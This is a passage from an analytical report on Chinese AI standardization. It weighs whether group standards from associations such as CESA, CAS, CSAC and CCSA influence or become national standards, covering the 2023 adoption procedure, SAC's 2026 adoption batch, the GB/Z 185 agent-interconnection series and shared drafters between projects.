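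Associations still write their own tests despite hopes for unity. By November 2025 the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA, 中国电子工业标准化技术协会) had added T/CESA 1436.1, which sets out dimensions, tasks, metrics and methods for evaluating language models. CESA's *13 项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025) describes it as a guide for testing organisations. The standard's title includes 慧聚智评, apparently the name of an evaluation programme, which may explain why CESA wanted its own standard. A developer could end up with several scores for the same model that customers cannot easily compare.

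### Similar texts and influence

A similar title is not enough to show that a group standard influenced a later national one. In April 2019 CESA issued T/CESA 1040—2019, a code of practice on data labelling for machine learning. The national standard GB/T 42755-2023, which has almost exactly the same Chinese title, came out four years later. The association's text might have been the model for the national one, but both texts could equally have drawn on the same industry practice.

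Similar wording is only slightly better evidence. The chamber and TC260 both want labellers and reviewers to be different people, but so would almost anyone designing a quality check. A citation is stronger evidence because it shows that the drafters knew of the other text, but it can still mean little in practice. The chamber, for example, lists GB/T 45674 as a reference but never uses it.

Group and national standards with similar titles are the easiest to find and compare, so overlap will tend to look more common than it is. Associations have published more than 131,000 group standards, and China issued more than 40 national standards on AI between the start of 2025 and June 2026, according to 钛媒体. A handful of comparisons from that many texts can show that overlap and gap-filling both occur, but not how often.

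## Whether group standards become national standards

China has had a procedure for adopting group standards as national standards since 18 August 2023, when SAMR issued interim provisions, effective the same day. CAS and any other association that meets the conditions can use it. Similar wording alone proves little about influence, but a national standard that formally adopts a group standard must name it in the preface.

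### The adoption procedure

Only the association that published a group standard may apply for its conversion, according to the English translation in SESEC's *Interim Provisions on Conversion of Association Standards into Recommended National Standards* (2023). A company that helped write the standard cannot apply on its own. SAC can suggest conversion to an association, but the association may refuse.

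To be adopted as a national standard, a group standard must fall within the scope of recommended national standards and have "advanced and leading" technical content. It must also have been on the national platform for two years, with good results. The association must follow the new national standard on good practice and send a certificate to prove it. This requirement gives the good-practice standard some force, since an association that ignores it presumably gives up the chance to have its standards adopted.

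| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The association | It sends SAC the standard, test results, evidence of use and a copyright statement, and recommends a national committee to take charge |
| Evaluation | Experts convened by a national evaluation body | They judge the need for the standard, its cost, its patents and how widely people accept it |
| Project decision | SAC | It asks the committee for its opinion, publishes the project and deals with objections |
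| Drafting and review | The national committee | It can skip the preparatory stage and, where consensus is already strong, cut public comment to as little as seven days |
| Approval | SAC | It approves and numbers the standard |

The committee has twelve months from the start of the project to submit the text for approval, or SAC ends the project. In principle, the national standard keeps the group standard's technical content, with only editorial changes. If several group standards cover the same subject, SAC picks the best one. SAC owns the copyright in the national standard.

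The provisions do not require the association to withdraw its own standard afterwards. But the two texts would be nearly identical, and the May 2026 draft of the new code would require associations to check their older standards for such repetition.

Because AI changes quickly, the two-year wait could easily cancel out the time saved in drafting. Suppose an association had published the text of TC260-003 as a group standard on 29 February 2024, the day TC260 released it. The association could not have applied for adoption until the end of February 2026, ten months after TC260's own successor to the document, GB/T 45654, came out.

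TC260's role could also be an obstacle. SAC would probably consult TC260 about any group standard on chatbot safety, and TC260 would then run the drafting and review. An association that wanted to replace part of GB/T 45654 would need the cooperation of TC260, which wrote that standard.

### What SAC has chosen to adopt

SAC (国家标准委, 2026) ordered 76 adoption projects on 28 January, the first batch of the year. Each has a project period of "6", presumably months, which is half the maximum. The batch is equivalent to about six in every 10,000 group standards now on the national platform. This figure leaves out all other batches, so it is not an adoption rate, but adoption is clearly unusual.

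Nine associations supplied the first 65 projects on the list, and CAS is not among them. The prefix T/CASAS, which appears 13 times, belongs to a semiconductor alliance in Beijing. Most of the 65 projects concern hardware and materials, such as wireless links, power chips, lighting and laboratory tests.

None of the 65 projects is about generative AI, large language models or agents. The nearest are three parts of a standard on "digital retina" systems, camera networks that analyse video as well as record it, and a standard for grading the quality of 3D digital humans. All four went to the national information technology committee, which is in charge of 21 of the 65 projects. TC260 appears only once, as deputy committee for the architecture of a short-range wireless system called NearLink (星闪). An association's AI standard therefore seems more likely to go to the information technology committee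 than to TC260, at least if it is about performance and not safety.

The list also casts doubt on whether SAC always applies the two-year rule. Twelve of the 65 group standards have 2025 in their numbers, so those editions cannot have been on the platform for two years by January 2026. Some may have replaced earlier editions that SAC counted towards the two years. Otherwise SAC must have waived the condition, which would mean that an association working on AI has a better chance of having its standards become national standards than the provisions suggest.

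CAS's smart-home standard, T/CAS 979, reached its second anniversary only in late November 2026. T/CAS 579, the older standard it cites, reached its own in 2024. Searches found no evidence that either standard, or any other CAS standard on AI, had been adopted, or that TC260 had adopted any association's standard on AI safety, although earlier or later batches may include one.

### Agents and the direct route

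Fewer AI group standards have become national standards than the official account would suggest. According to 央视新闻, new technologies and businesses often try out group standards first, and mature standards can then become industry or national ones. SAC went straight to national documents for AI agents, though they seem an ideal subject for starting with group standards.

The GB/Z 185 series sets out how AI agents from different companies connect. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that SAC announced the series on 26 June 2026 along with a Chinese protocol, the Agent Interconnection Protocols. The first part gives the general architecture, and the other six cover identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, discovery, interaction and tool use.

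A holiday-planning agent that needs to book a room would use the discovery and description parts to find a hotel's agent that can take bookings, and the identity parts to check that the hotel's agent is genuine. The two agents would then exchange messages under the interaction part, and the tool part would govern access to the booking system.

*《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026) uses the regulator's count of seven documents. Earlier that month, 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) counted eight but named only seven subjects.

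The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting, with more than 30 companies, universities and other organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. The institute had joined more than 80 organisations in launching an initiative on agent protocols at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A group of pilot users began to form in December 2025, with 27 organisations named in the first round, and the documents followed six months later. Inspur, a software company in the group, told 科技日报 that it had turned its own experience with agents into clauses of the standards. Inspur has an interest in saying so, but a large company that can bring its ideas straight to the national drafting group has little reason to spend two years waiting for an association's standard to qualify.

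The drafters of the national series could still have drawn on earlier group standards, such as the one on agents' abilities that the Internet Society of China published in December 2025. However, neither 科技日报 nor SESEC mentions a group standard as the basis of the series.

SAC now describes this as its general method for new technology. It first issues guiding documents to build agreement quickly and set limits on compliance early, and firmer standards can follow. SAC plans to make the identity code documents mandatory after pilot users test them. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need a Chinese identifier.

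The adoption procedure leads only to recommended national standards, so associations cannot use it to produce mandatory ones. The state may also set safety rules for agents without waiting for associations. In another notice, 国家标准委 (2026) ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including the one named in the notice's title, which covers basic security requirements for agent applications.

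TC260 also used its own material for chatbots when it turned TC260-003 into GB/T 45654. For TC260, a technical document serves much the same purpose as a group standard is meant to, and TC260 controls the whole process.

### An association with a formal partner

The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) has much closer ties to the state than the right to apply for adoption would give it. Its AI committee, TC602, works alongside the AI standards committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which drafts industry standards. According to SESEC, CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, said in July 2025 that the two committees had coordinated their preliminary review of standards and clearly divided their responsibilities.

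CCSA's committee dates from March 2018 and does early research on standards for telecoms, finance, cars and other industries. The ministry's committee, founded in December 2024, drafts and revises the industry standards. Ideas can presumably pass from one to the other well before there is a finished group standard to adopt. Wen also has roles on both sides, since SESEC lists him as an adviser to the ministry's committee at its December 2025 meeting. His description of the arrangement is well informed but hardly independent, and SESEC gives no example of a CCSA text that became an industry standard this way.

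The searches found no similar arrangement between CAS and TC260. CAS works with SAMR on the rules for associations, but 高's account of the societies' June 2026 pledge does not mention TC260. It mentions turning good group standards into international standards, but not into national ones. CAS and TC260 could still cooperate informally without having to announce it.

### Shared drafters

Informal influence is more likely to pass through people than through agreements. Chinese standards include lists of drafters, which can be used to look for this influence in a rough way, although they do not show who wrote what.

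TC260 named 35 organisations as drafters of TC260-003, and CSAC named 54 for its guidelines on services for minors. Eight organisations are on both lists:

- the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications
- iFlytek
- Ant Group
- Beike, a property platform
- DeepLang AI
- Guangzhou Dongyue
- Shanghai Glow-AI (上海稀宇)

Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei also took part in both, but each did so through different companies. Counting them brings the total to eleven, which is nearly a third of TC260's list and a fifth of CSAC's.

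Four individual drafters seem to match as well. One is Hao Chunliang, the third named drafter of TC260-003. The English translation of TC260's list gives names only in Latin letters, so a common name such as Zhang Zhen could belong to two different people.

Given the overlap, some of CSAC's drafters probably knew TC260's requirements first-hand. That fits the guidelines' reliance on TC260's national standards, but it does not show that any particular company or person brought a clause from one project to the other. Large AI developers have good reasons to join every drafting group that might affect them, so some of the same names would appear even if the two projects were unrelated.

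CSAC issued its guidelines twenty months after TC260-003, so any influence between the two texts ran from the national committee to the association. Showing influence in the other direction would require an earlier group standard whose drafters later joined a national project and carried recognisable clauses into it.

CAS is on neither list. Even if the same company had helped draft both TC260-003 and T/CAS 979, that would be weak evidence of a link between the two standards, because some companies make both smart-home products and chatbots.

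The China Electronics Standardization Institute is a more promising link between group and national standards. It is the lead drafter of TC260-003 and led the work on agents. It is also the first-named drafter of all three CESA standards among the Standardization Administration of China's first 65 adoption projects, though those three concern blockchain, not AI. Because the institute drafts both kinds of standards, it can reuse its own work without formal adoption, and an association that works with it probably has better access to national standards than CAS does.

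### The national programme

State bodies are writing AI standards on a scale that leaves few obvious subjects untouched. SAMR, the industry ministry and others are coordinating 146 national AI standard projects, 祝 (2026), in *智能体互联首套国家级标准体系发布，AI进入“协同时代”*, reported in July. They include standards for:

- robots, world models and other new technology
- computing infrastructure, compilers and open-source platforms
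- large models in steel, power, construction and transport
- the safety of AI in finance, education, health care and emergency management

By the end of 2025, the industry ministry's committee had more than 800 member organisations, and 88 of its standards had passed review by its working groups, according to SESEC. SESEC thinks this committee may compete with SC42, the national AI subcommittee, which had already developed more than 80 national and industry standards by July 2025. Because both state committees want to cover the field, associations could have less room for their own standards.

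The programme covers several subjects that an association might have hoped to standardize first. One is large models in steelmaking, a standard that a steel trade body would once have been expected to write. SAC also issues guiding documents early, which weakens the associations' main advantage, speed. National standards are even starting to cover the assessment of companies, a useful source of work for associations. SESEC reports that TC260 is preparing a standard for assessing the maturity of AI enterprises.

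National standards can also lead associations to write group standards, because general requirements often need more detail before a particular industry can use them. For example, GB/Z 185 might let a hospital's agent identify an insurer's agent, but the two organisations would still have to agree which medical records the agents may exchange. A health association could set those rules in a group standard and cite the national series for everything else. CSAC took a similar approach in its guidelines on minors.

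The growth of national AI standards could plausibly hinder the adoption of some group standards and make others easier to write. Associations that write general standards on AI safety or agents will increasingly find that a national standard already exists, and SAC would have little reason to adopt a second one. If an association writes for a narrow group of users, it has more national material to build on than it had two years ago. Its standard may be useful to those users for years without ever becoming a candidate for national adoption.
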